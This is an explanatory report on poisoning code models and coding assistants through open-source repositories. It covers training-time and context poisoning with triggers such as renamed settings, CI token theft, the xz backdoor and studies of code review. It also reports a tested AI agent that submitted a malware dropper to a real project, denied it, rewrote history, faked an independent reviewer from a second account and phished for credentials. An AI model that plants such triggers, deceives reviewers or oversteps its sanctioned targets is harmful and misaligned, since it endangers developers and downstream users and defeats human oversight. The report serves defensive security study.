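# Poisoning code models through open-source repositories: commit access, code review and defences

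## What is the path from a minor contributor's commit to a trusted developer's code?

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Much of it is hosted on sites such as GitHub, where strangers propose changes to each other's projects. A code model is a language model that writes, completes or reviews program code. Code models are trained on open-source projects and also read them while in use, so an attacker can influence a model's output by changing a project. In an attack that researchers call poisoning, someone with few rights in a project can plant text or code that later leads a code model to produce something dangerous for a more trusted developer. The planted material looks harmless and may do no harm when the program runs.

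The trigger is the planted pattern that makes the model misbehave. The payload is the harmful result the attacker wants, such as a function with a security hole or a command that copies out a password. Activation happens when the trusted developer's ordinary work exposes the model to the trigger. It can come months after the trigger is planted and does not require the attacker to be present.

### How a change gets into a project

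Most projects keep their history with a program called Git. A commit is a saved set of changes, with a record of who made them and when. As GitHub's *Writing code for a project* explains, people with write access usually work on a branch, a separate line of work inside the project's repository. People without it make a fork, their own copy of the repository. Both groups then open a pull request, a proposal that others can discuss and review. Merging the pull request makes the changes part of the project. From time to time the maintainers publish a release, a packaged version for users to download.

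What a person may do along the way depends on their role. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* sets out five, each of which includes everything in the rows above it:

| Role | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Read | Fork the code, open issues, send pull requests from a fork, comment on other people's pull requests |
| Triage | Label, assign and close issues and pull requests; request reviews |
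| Write | Push commits, give approvals that count, merge pull requests, edit automated workflows and their secrets, create releases, publish packages |
| Maintain | Push to protected branches, change some project settings |
| Admin | Set the protection rules, manage access, merge into a protected branch with no approving review |

The biggest increase in access is from triage to write. Write access lets someone who could previously only suggest changes ship software to users, unless another rule prevents it. Projects on a personal account have even fewer steps. GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository* lists only an owner and collaborators, and every collaborator can push, merge and release.

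Projects can add finer limits to these roles. They can require a review before anyone merges into the main branch, name "code owners" whose review GitHub requests automatically when certain files change, or block pushes to particular file paths. Someone's role alone therefore doesn't show how far a project trusts them. Below, a "low-trust contributor" is anyone whose changes need another person's approval or who may change only part of a project. A "trusted contributor" is anyone who can merge or release code, or whose changes get little checking.

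### Training data and context

In training-time poisoning, planted material ends up in a model's training data and changes the model itself. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that a few crafted files in the training set were enough to make the autocompletion models of the day suggest ECB, an old encryption mode that leaks patterns in the message, wherever a programmer had to choose a mode. The attacker in their set-up never touches the victim's files, so the trigger has to be something the victim will type anyway, such as the start of a call to an encryption library.

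*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's aim formally. The training set becomes D′ = D_clean ∪ D_poison. A model trained on D′ should perform about as well as a clean model on ordinary inputs, and should give the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs with probability at least τ, a high threshold such as 0.9. The first condition keeps the attack hidden, because somebody would notice if the model got worse at everything.

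Context poisoning targets the text sent to the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. When a developer asks a coding assistant for help, the assistant sends the model the unfinished code along with other parts of the project. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) lists source code, README files and configuration files among the material that assistants pick up automatically. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined seven major assistants in *XOXO*. All seven gathered context automatically, and none let the developer view, limit or log what they had gathered. The model receives snippets by different authors as a single string, with nothing to mark who wrote which line.

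Context poisoning and training poisoning differ in how long the damage lasts and how far it spreads. After someone deletes the planted line, context poisoning generally stops once the assistant no longer picks it up. A model trained on the line may keep the behaviour it learned until someone retrains or replaces it, and carries that behaviour into every project where the trigger appears. Terms for these attacks vary between papers. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 papers and sorted the attacks into "backdoor" attacks, which happen during training, and "adversarial" attacks, which alter what a finished model receives. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection, the 2025 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST similarly treats control of training data and control of the resources a model consults as separate capabilities.

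### Backdoors in code and tampered models

An ordinary backdoor is in the program itself. Someone commits malicious code, or hides it among build files as in the xz compression library, and a careful enough reader could find it. A poisoned repository may contain no such code, because the vulnerable function doesn't exist until a model writes it for somebody else. Schuster and colleagues point out that each line of production code can commonly be traced to one developer's commit and goes through review, which makes it hard for a rogue developer to insert a vulnerability. That gives an attacker a good reason to go through a model instead.

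Poisoning a repository is different from tampering with a model directly, which Schuster and colleagues call model poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This requires access to something like the server that runs the training or the editor plugin that hosts the model. An attacker can also build a poisoned model and upload it to a public site for others to use. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes this option in its threat model.

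An attacker who can only poison data has much less control but many more places to try. A training set draws on thousands of repositories, and each owner can change their own files. Getting a repository into the set wasn't hard in 2020. About 600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, and anyone with enough spare accounts can give a project stars.

### A small example

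Larder is an invented project, a Python program that restaurants use to order from suppliers. Ines is a volunteer with permission to change one file, `settings.py`. Tomas, a maintainer, uses a coding assistant and has the password to the release account, from which every restaurant gets its updates.

Ines proposes renaming a setting in `settings.py` that no other file uses yet, from `SUPPLIER_URL` to `SUPPLIER_TEST_URL`. The program behaves as before, and another maintainer merges the change in a minute. A week later, Tomas asks his assistant for a function to download price lists. The assistant sends `settings.py` to the model along with the request. Test code often skips checking a server's security certificate, and because the setting's name now includes "test", the model writes a function that skips the check too. The function works, so Tomas accepts it, commits it and publishes a new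 version through the release account. Anyone who can intercept traffic between a restaurant and its supplier's server can now send the restaurant forged prices.

The new name is the trigger, the missing check is the payload, and Tomas's reasonable request activates the attack. Ines did not have permission to change the download code or publish a release. No one knows whether this rename would work on any particular model, but Štorek and colleagues got GitHub Copilot to produce insecure code by renaming one variable.

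Suppose instead that Tomas uses a coding agent, a code model that can also run commands and use accounts on his behalf. Then the payload could be a command rather than code, such as one that reads the release password and sends it to Ines.

### What the attacker can do, know and gain

Ines fits SLSA's description of an adversary who has no special administrator privileges and follows the project's official process. SLSA is a framework for securing the software supply chain. Security researchers state such assumptions about an attacker in a threat model. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) has a typical one. The attacker can write or rename files, perhaps through a pull request, in a repository that the victim later opens, but cannot directly alter the assistant's built-in instructions or intercept its network traffic. For training-time poisoning, Ye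 and colleagues assume the attacker can publish repositories, send pull requests to popular projects and post snippets on forums, but has no access to the victim's private data, training machines or model parameters.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to commit anything. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) considers a contributor who can at most view the code and open issues. The contributor writes instructions in an issue and waits for a repository owner, who may mean no harm, to add the tag that starts the AI assistant.

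The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. Štorek and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the same assistant at home and watches its network traffic to learn what it sends. Guessing which assistant the target uses is feasible because organisations tend to settle on a few, and the issue tracker may show what the team will build next. The assistants also run their models with little randomness, so a trigger that works in the attacker's tests will probably work on the target. Testing is harder for an attacker who poisons training data, since the model may not exist yet. Schuster and colleagues' attacker needs a large collection of public code and a rough idea of the kind of model, but not its exact architecture.

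A trusted developer usually activates the trigger during ordinary work, but in some projects no person needs to. *GitInject* (2026) studies agents that run automatically when a pull request arrives. These agents hold a token with write access to the repository while they read text from outsiders. A project can require a maintainer to approve each run, but any run the maintainer approves is still exposed.

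The attack gives Ines only the rights that Tomas has and she lacks. If she could already publish releases, she would have little reason to target his assistant.

### Whose name is on the code

Git records Tomas as the author of the download function, so anyone who looks up who wrote the faulty line finds him. Ines's rename is in a different file, with a different date. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that AI assistance undermines the standard assumption that a commit's author wrote the code, or even reviewed it in detail. Some tools label AI-assisted code in the commit message, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that routine operations, such as squashing several commits into one or copying code elsewhere, can separate the label from the code.

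The name on a pull request matters because reviewers say it affects their trust. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. For pull requests by humans, 77.9% said the author's track record influences their initial trust, and 52.6% said that trusting the author's reasoning is one of the ways they verify non-trivial logic. For AI-authored pull requests, only 15.0% would trust the output because the tests pass. Reviewers may therefore trust a payload more if it arrives under Tomas's name.

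Downstream users do something similar. *Trusting code in the wild* (2023) surveyed Rust programmers, and 50.5% said the reputation of a dependency's developers often or always affects how carefully they review its changes. Only 24.4% often or always reviewed those changes.

But the surveys rely on people's descriptions of themselves. In an experiment reported in *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students six patches to a Java charting library and varied whether the author appeared as a senior developer on $100 an hour or a junior one on $40. Eye tracking showed that the label changed where the students looked, but the label made no significant difference to their performance. The sample is small, and a pay rate on a bug report is a weak substitute for ten years of working with someone, so the result doesn't disprove the surveys. It is still plausible that Tomas's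 code gets less checking, but there is better evidence for what reviewers believe than for what they do.

### The path as a product

For the attack to succeed, five things have to happen in a row. The project accepts the change (A). The model meets it, in training or in context (M). The model generates the payload (G). The developer accepts the payload (D). Later checks, such as review, tests and security scans, miss it (S). The probability of the whole is

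P(harm) = P(A) × P(M | A) × P(G | A, M) × P(D | A, M, G) × P(S | A, M, G, D)

where the bar means "given that". With invented values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is about 0.07. No single step looks like much of a barrier there, and still the attack fails 93 times in 100. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts at those odds would get through at least once with a probability of about 75%. Real attempts aren't independent, of course, since a project that catches Ines once will probably stop taking her changes.

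Some set-ups remove a step. An automated agent that reads unmerged pull requests makes step A unnecessary. If the developer already lets an agent run tools without asking, no one can refuse the payload at step D.

No study measures the whole path from commit to accepted code. Štorek and colleagues test what models generate when given the altered code, and assume that it has already been merged. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) also starts with malicious code in the repository, and counts an attack as successful when a dummy server receives a planted secret. Oh and colleagues study only the developer's decision. They gave professional programmers poisoned tools, and those with a ChatGPT-like tool accepted the poisoned code in 70 to 90% of instances. That study dates from 2023 and had 30 participants across three groups. A newer experiment with 44 professionals, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code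 Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), involved no poisoning, but it suggests that developers still can't be relied on to catch insecure code. Nobody produced a fully secure solution, with or without GitHub Copilot, and many didn't realise that their code was insecure.

Success rates for the separate steps have to come from the same attack before they are multiplied, because they depend on each other. A blatant trigger might work better on the model but be less likely to get past the reviewer, and a crude payload may be easy both to elicit and to spot. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses rates from the same attack for a related problem, planted text in the long-term memory of AI agents. It multiplies the rates at which the agent stores the text, retrieves what it stored, and then uses what it retrieved. Even a careful multiplication can mislead. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026),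 multiplying the phases gave an estimated 0.084 chance that one kind of network attack runs to completion, while evidence on full attack chains gave an estimate of 0.60, about seven times as high.

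## How do attackers get commits into projects they do not control?

Ines already had permission to change one file in Larder, but most attackers start with no permissions. An outsider can do honest work until the maintainers grant more access, or can steal the account of someone who already has it. An outsider can also attack the programs that build and test the project, which often hold a token (a kind of password for software) that can be used to write to the repository. Another method is to send a pull request that fixes a real bug but also hides something else. Attackers combine these methods, and in the best-known case the preparation took more than two years.

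### Two years of honest work on xz

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan came to share control of the project and then put a backdoor in it.

Jia Tan's first patch, in October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. The patches that followed look fine even in retrospect, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022. That April, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was taking too long to get in, although Collin had already accepted four patches. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and a second complainer, "Dennis Ens", suggested that he pass the project on to somebody else. The journalist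 Brian Krebs later found that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches. Cox thinks the addresses were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan had write access and was merging commits directly. Jia Tan's first release came out in March 2023.

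Some of the groundwork looked like ordinary maintenance. Jia Tan, the attacker, arranged to receive the reports on xz from a Google service that tests open-source software for bugs. In June 2023 a "Hans Jansen" contributed patches that let the library pick the fastest version of a checksum function when a program starts. Collin reworked the final version. The change could have been an innocent speed-up, but it also gave the backdoor a way to take control before the system locked the relevant part of memory. Jansen then disappeared until March 2024, when he asked Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the backdoored version.

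The backdoor had two parts. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan committed some binary files to the test data folder. A compression library is tested on odd and damaged files, and the project's README had long explained that people had made many of them by hand, so there was no source code to read. The new files contained most of the attack in disguised form but did nothing by themselves.

The second part was in the release archive, not in the repository. Linux distributions commonly build xz from this archive, a bundle of files that a maintainer prepares, which normally includes a few build scripts that the repository lacks. In the archive for version 5.6.0, which Jia Tan published the next day, one of those scripts had extra lines that extracted the hidden code from the test files and put it into the finished library when someone built the package. Collin's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, confirms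 that Jia Tan created and signed the archives.

The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it in a way that loads the xz library. On those systems, someone who knew the secret could send hidden commands at the start of a connection and run them without logging in.

Andres Freund found the backdoor by accident. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that over several weeks he had noticed logins on some Debian machines using a lot of processor time, and a tool for finding memory errors reporting problems in xz. In his example, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to the official release. He went public on 29 March 2024, five weeks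 after the release of xz 5.6.0. By then, the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

The attack also nearly failed because a developer had proposed on 29 February that the component linking OpenSSH to xz should stop loading the library, to make that component smaller. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the backdoor. Jia Tan dealt with the error reports by replacing the test files, and wrote in the commit that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

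### Where xz resembles a planted trigger

The xz attack is the closest documented match to the one Ines attempts, although it involved no code model, because the attacker planted the material in one place and left other people to activate it in another. The test files were harmless in the repository. Routine builds by packagers at Debian, Fedora and elsewhere activated the payload, which then reached users through the distributions' own channels. Someone who had reviewed every commit would have found some unreadable files but no code that used them, not even, as Freund noted, in the tests.

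The extra lines in the build script also took effect only on 64-bit Linux machines with particular build tools, and only during a build that produces a Debian or Red Hat package. Freund thought the last condition was probably there to hinder investigators. A poisoned model is likewise meant to misbehave only under specific conditions.

Unlike Ines's renamed setting, the xz test files contained the malicious code itself. Jia Tan also needed the right to publish releases, because the test files were useless without the altered build script. In Ines's attack, the trusted developer's own code assistant replaces that script. She needs only one merged commit, not the rights that whoever used the name Jia Tan spent fourteen months earning. Her attack is less reliable, though, because a build script does the same thing every time and a model may not.

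### Reputation in days instead of years

On 1 February 2026 a GitHub profile for an AI agent appeared under the name Kai Gritun. Within days the agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects, which led to 23 commits in 22 of them. Its targets included Nx, a widely used development tool, and Cloudflare's software kit for building web services. Nothing on the profile identified it as an AI agent. This became known only because the agent emailed a developer to offer its help, starting with small jobs to prove its quality.

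The security firm that reported this activity interpreted it as reputation farming, or collecting merged commits in respected projects to look trustworthy later. That may be right, but the numbers don't show that anyone planned an attack. The same record would fit someone advertising a coding service, and the email reads like a sales pitch.

Whatever the motive, nearly a quarter of the projects accepted a contribution from an account with no earlier history. By contrast, Jia Tan waited more than three months for a first merged commit in a single project. Merged commits do not amount to write access, and about one commit in each of 22 projects earns far less trust than Collin placed in Jia Tan. But merged commits in well-known projects are the kind of track record that most practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they go by. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral: meet the maintainers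 building and securing it*, maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, describe cruder attempts in which people duplicate other contributors' pull requests. The article lists this under reputation as an attack surface.

### A real bug fix with malware inside

An attacker with no reputation can still send a change that works as described but also does something undisclosed. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested this on the Linux kernel by submitting deliberately flawed patches. In July 2026, an AI agent tried it on a public project without anyone telling it to.

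The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two such networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a restricted group for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the models because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions while pursuing a single plan.

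That plan rested on a mistake. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a repository whose name happened to match. The repository led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record in the test network. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI. The agent concluded that if it could get malware into the second developer's software, an automatic update would carry the malware onto a machine it was supposed to break into. It opened a pull request containing a working bug fix and a hidden dropper, which is code that installs malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the dropper could have infected anyone developing the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

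A bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent posted a denial and rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to pose in the thread as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, it thanked the second for its independent verification. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the model's reasoning, in which the agent planned to delay the second post so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated."

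SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir told Reuters he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request. The agent's campaign had lasted 34 hours.

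The second account, like Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens in 2022, made one party's wishes look like the opinion of several people. The attempt failed because the malware did something observable when Demir ran it. If the pull request had only renamed a setting, he would have learned nothing by running the code.

AISI notes that it gave the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so these were not the conditions in which the public uses the models. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, though OpenAI (2026) adds that the task prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI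 found no resulting real-world harm. It observed only a few events and couldn't say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

Uncertainty about whether the maintainer was real doesn't explain Mythos 5's behaviour very well. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. To the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, though when questioned separately it generally said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.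 Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 0 to 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its samples, its reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

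### Stolen accounts and careless tokens

The AISI agent also tried to bypass the maintainer's approval. According to SC Media, it sent two developers targeted emails, some with malicious downloads, to try to get GitHub credentials and merge the pull request itself. The attempt failed. If it had worked, the agent could have used a trusted person's name, history and access rights without having to build up its own.

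Other people may struggle to tell whether a malicious commit came from a stolen account or a dishonest colleague. When Freund disclosed the xz backdoor, he considered whether someone had broken into the committer's system, but thought this less likely because the committer had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various mailing lists. A thief who made a single commit without discussing it would leave much less evidence.

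An attacker can get commits into a project by stealing an automation token, without pretending to be anyone. Many projects use a build service that automatically compiles and tests code, sometimes for every new pull request. The service needs a token to fetch the code, but the token may have far more rights than that job requires. In July 2025 an attacker used such a token to get malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs as an extension to the Visual Studio Code editor.

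*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) describes how an attacker committed malicious code to the extension's open-source repository. The repository used CodeBuild, Amazon's build service, with a token whose permissions were too broad, and the attacker obtained that token. The release process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0. AWS then revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

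The attacker obtained the token through a pull request. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that a build runs whatever code a contributor submits, so a malicious pull request can read the token from the build machine's memory. The build starts before a maintainer reviews or merges the pull request, so a project that reviews every pull request carefully may still be exposed.

A syntax error by the attacker limited the damage. AWS states that the code reached users but failed to execute because of the error, and so changed nothing in customers' systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, records instead that the code ran when the extension started, and that the error stopped its call to Amazon Q's command-line tool. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, also says that the code ran on users' machines before failing. The accounts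 agree that it did no harm. The attempted call means that the attacker wanted to use the AI tool already installed on the developer's computer, which is close to the version of Ines's attack in which Tomas has a coding agent.

In January 2026, AWS (2026) disclosed another weakness, in the filter meant to restrict automatic builds to approved contributors. AWS checked its logs and found that only the researchers who demonstrated the problem had exploited it.

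Attackers can also use software to search for weak automation. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, of the software monitoring company Datadog, found malicious issues and pull requests in two of the company's public repositories. They came from hackerbot-claw, an AI agent that attacked various open-source projects in late February and early March 2026. It targeted GitHub's automated workflows, including those that use language models. The attacker who compromised the coding tool Cline that same February got in through text that an AI agent read in an issue, and so didn't need a commit.

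## How much open-source code is reviewed, and what do human reviewers notice?

An attacker with a stolen token can bypass a project's reviewers, but Ines needs another maintainer to merge her rename. How much this hinders her depends on whether that maintainer reads the change and would notice anything wrong with it. Researchers have measured both for ordinary code. The review gap consists of changes that reach a project, or a model's input, without an effective security check by anyone but their author, including changes that nobody else reads and changes whose reviewer misses the problem.

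### Changes that nobody reviews

Git doesn't record who reviewed a commit, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) built a tool called Depdive to do this for packages, the reusable software that developers download from registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python).

Depdive audits one update at a time. It downloads the old and new versions from the registry and uses version tags to find the matching commits in the project's repository. It sets aside anything in the new version that it can't trace to the repository. For each remaining line that the update added or removed, it finds the commit responsible and looks for signs that a second person was involved. Any one of these is enough:

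- someone reviewed the pull request with GitHub's review feature;
- one account opened the pull request and another merged it;
- one account wrote the commit and another committed it;
- a separate review tool, such as Gerrit, left a record of a review.

An update's review coverage is the share of its traceable changed lines that pass this test.

Imtiaz and Williams took the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and their latest ten updates as of the end of 2021. Depdive could analyse 24,944 updates, about three quarters of the total. Of those with traceable changes, 11.0% were fully reviewed, 52.5% partly and 36.5% not at all. In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code was reviewed. Only 9.0% of packages had every update fully reviewed, while 29.7% had no reviewed code in any of them. The median was 52.7% on PyPI but only 5.9% on npm. Depdive often couldn't trace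 the main code in npm packages because a program had translated it from another language, but the median was still only 6.1% for npm updates whose files were all traceable.

The tool also found that 20.1% of updates contained at least one file that wasn't in the repository. Most of these "phantom files" are innocent compiled programs, generated code, or local files that a maintainer packaged by accident. But someone who reads every commit will never see them, and the altered build script in the xz attack reached users as a phantom file.

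These percentages could be too low, because some projects review code outside GitHub. Of 96 maintainers who answered a survey about their own package's results, seven said this had happened. The percentages could also be too high. About 40% of the commits that Depdive counted as reviewed qualified only because different accounts had written and merged or committed them, which doesn't show that anyone read the code. Ines's rename, which a maintainer merged in a minute, would count as reviewed, and so would a pull request that a dishonest maintainer opened from a second account and then approved. The data also predate the spread of coding agents, so today's percentages may be quite different.

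The pattern behind the averages will probably hold longer than the averages themselves. Review coverage tended to be either very high or very low, and Imtiaz and Williams attribute the low figures to small teams whose maintainers review outsiders' pull requests but not each other's changes. Commits from low-trust contributors are therefore among the most likely to be reviewed.

In the careful projects, the commits that escaped review often changed only configuration or documentation. Of the 48 maintainers who explained why they disagreed with Depdive's results, 15 said that such changes shouldn't count. But Imtiaz and Williams point out that attackers have brought in malicious packages by editing the configuration file that lists a project's dependencies. Unreviewed changes of this kind are also a concern with coding assistants, which can include READMEs and unused settings in the text they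 send to a model.

Depdive's figures leave out some of that text. The tool examines only the files a project publishes in its package, and many projects keep their tests and automation scripts only in the repository, where an assistant working there can read them. If maintainers treat these files as casually as they treat configuration, review coverage could be lower for what a model reads than for what users install.

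### What reviewers notice in ordinary code

Reviewers miss a lot even when they do read the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. One version of the change allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. The other failed to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit. The underlying mistake in both versions is that the program uses input without checking it.

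The SQL injection was far easier to find. Of the 80 people who got that version, 52 found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 who got the version with negative numbers. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it try again. This time, 13 more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the negative-number flaw. Sixty people never found theirs, 45 of them in the negative-number group. Some of them mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

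So reviewers are much better at recognising an attack they have seen before than at working out an unfamiliar one. This makes them less likely to spot a trigger than an SQL injection, which textbooks have taught for years, because few reviewers have ever seen an attack that works through the name of a variable.

A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested two ways of helping reviewers find security problems. Its 150 participants reviewed a change that let users register for a web service. The change could write a user's password to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Of the 33 people who got no special instructions, one found the logged password and seven found the MD5 problem. Of the 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the logged password and 25 found the MD5 problem.

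Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received the security instruction as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. The detection rate for both flaws combined was 12% without the instruction and 54% with it, counting reviewers who also got a checklist. The instruction therefore made detection about four and a half times as likely, which is still a very large effect for one request.

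The checklists added no significant benefit. One had 22 questions, and the other had seven, all relevant to that change. A checklist can help a reviewer find the right line, but the reviewer still needs the knowledge to judge it. One participant with a checklist looked at MD5 and thought it was a good choice. Another participant, who hadn't received the security instruction, said they would have assumed that someone else was doing a separate security assessment.

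Projects should probably ask for security reviews, since asking takes almost no effort. But each participant reviewed only one change, and the request may lose some of its effect when a maintainer sees it on every pull request for a year.

Neither experiment tested a deliberate attack. The researchers wanted flaws that a reviewer could find by reading the change, and in the 2022 study they checked this with two security engineers, who found both flaws. An attacker wants a flaw that reviewers will miss, and can keep revising a change until it looks innocent. Every change in the experiments also contained a flaw, whereas a maintainer might read hundreds of honest pull requests for each malicious one. But maintainers know their own code and have more to lose, so they may pay closer attention than volunteers in an online study. We therefore can't estimate how often reviewers would catch Ines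 from the 21% who found the negative-number flaw at the first attempt.

### Deliberate flaws sent to the Linux kernel

Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, tried to study deliberate attacks on the Linux kernel's maintainers. They called their patches "hypocrite commits" because each fixed a small bug while creating a worse one.

The method relies on an "immature vulnerability", which is code that would be dangerous if one more condition held. For example, a function may use an object safely as long as nothing has released the object's memory. A patch that fixes a memory leak by releasing the object earlier can make the function dangerous. Reviewers see a sensible fix because the line that becomes dangerous is already in the project and doesn't appear in the patch.

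Wu and Lu (2020) describe their experiment in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They used an analysis tool to find three immature vulnerabilities, and wrote three patches of under five lines each that would complete them. They emailed the patches to the kernel community from an account that hid their identities. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. They say none of the bad patches became a commit in any branch of Linux.

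Other accounts differ. In a timeline quoted in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021), the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which investigated the incident, listed five patches sent under false identities in August 2020. According to a post on the Openwall mailing list (2021), one of the study's patches got into the kernel but was harmless because its author had misunderstood what a kernel function does. The board concluded that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (2021).

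That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Wu and Lu's description of maintainers approving patches. Ignoring a patch also doesn't show that anyone saw the flaw in it. The study can't give a detection rate because it had so few patches and there is so much disagreement about what happened to them. Its more useful contribution is the idea that a patch can be dangerous because of code outside it.

Many people objected to the experiment itself. In December 2020, Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers wrote to the chairs of the conference that had accepted the paper. They argued in their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on open-source developers. Wu and Lu hadn't sought ethical approval beforehand. Their university's review board later decided that the work wasn't human research, but many kernel developers rejected that decision.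 Wu and Lu conceded that they had wasted maintainers' time.

The dispute grew in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, also at Minnesota, sent the kernel another faulty patch. One developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. LWN reported that the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman took it for more of the same research and began reverting commits from the university's addresses. In the exchange with Cook, Pavel Machek objected that there had been no deception in 2021. Cook agreed that Kroah-Hartman's announcement should have separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones. So even experienced maintainers had trouble telling an honest bad patch from a malicious one. The cleanup also took a lot of work, and the board thanked 85 developers for reviewing the university's old commits again.

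The researchers apologised, and the University of Minnesota called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Wu and Lu's paper did not appear in the conference proceedings. In a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), David A. Wheeler noted that the paper had been withdrawn and that the IEEE, the conference's sponsor, had said the work hadn't followed ethical guidelines.

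*An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) explains that the researchers didn't ask the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches. The ethical objection stands, but the practical worry was reasonable. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking people to think about security greatly changed the results. Any study of how maintainers behave when they aren't expecting an attack faces the same difficulty.

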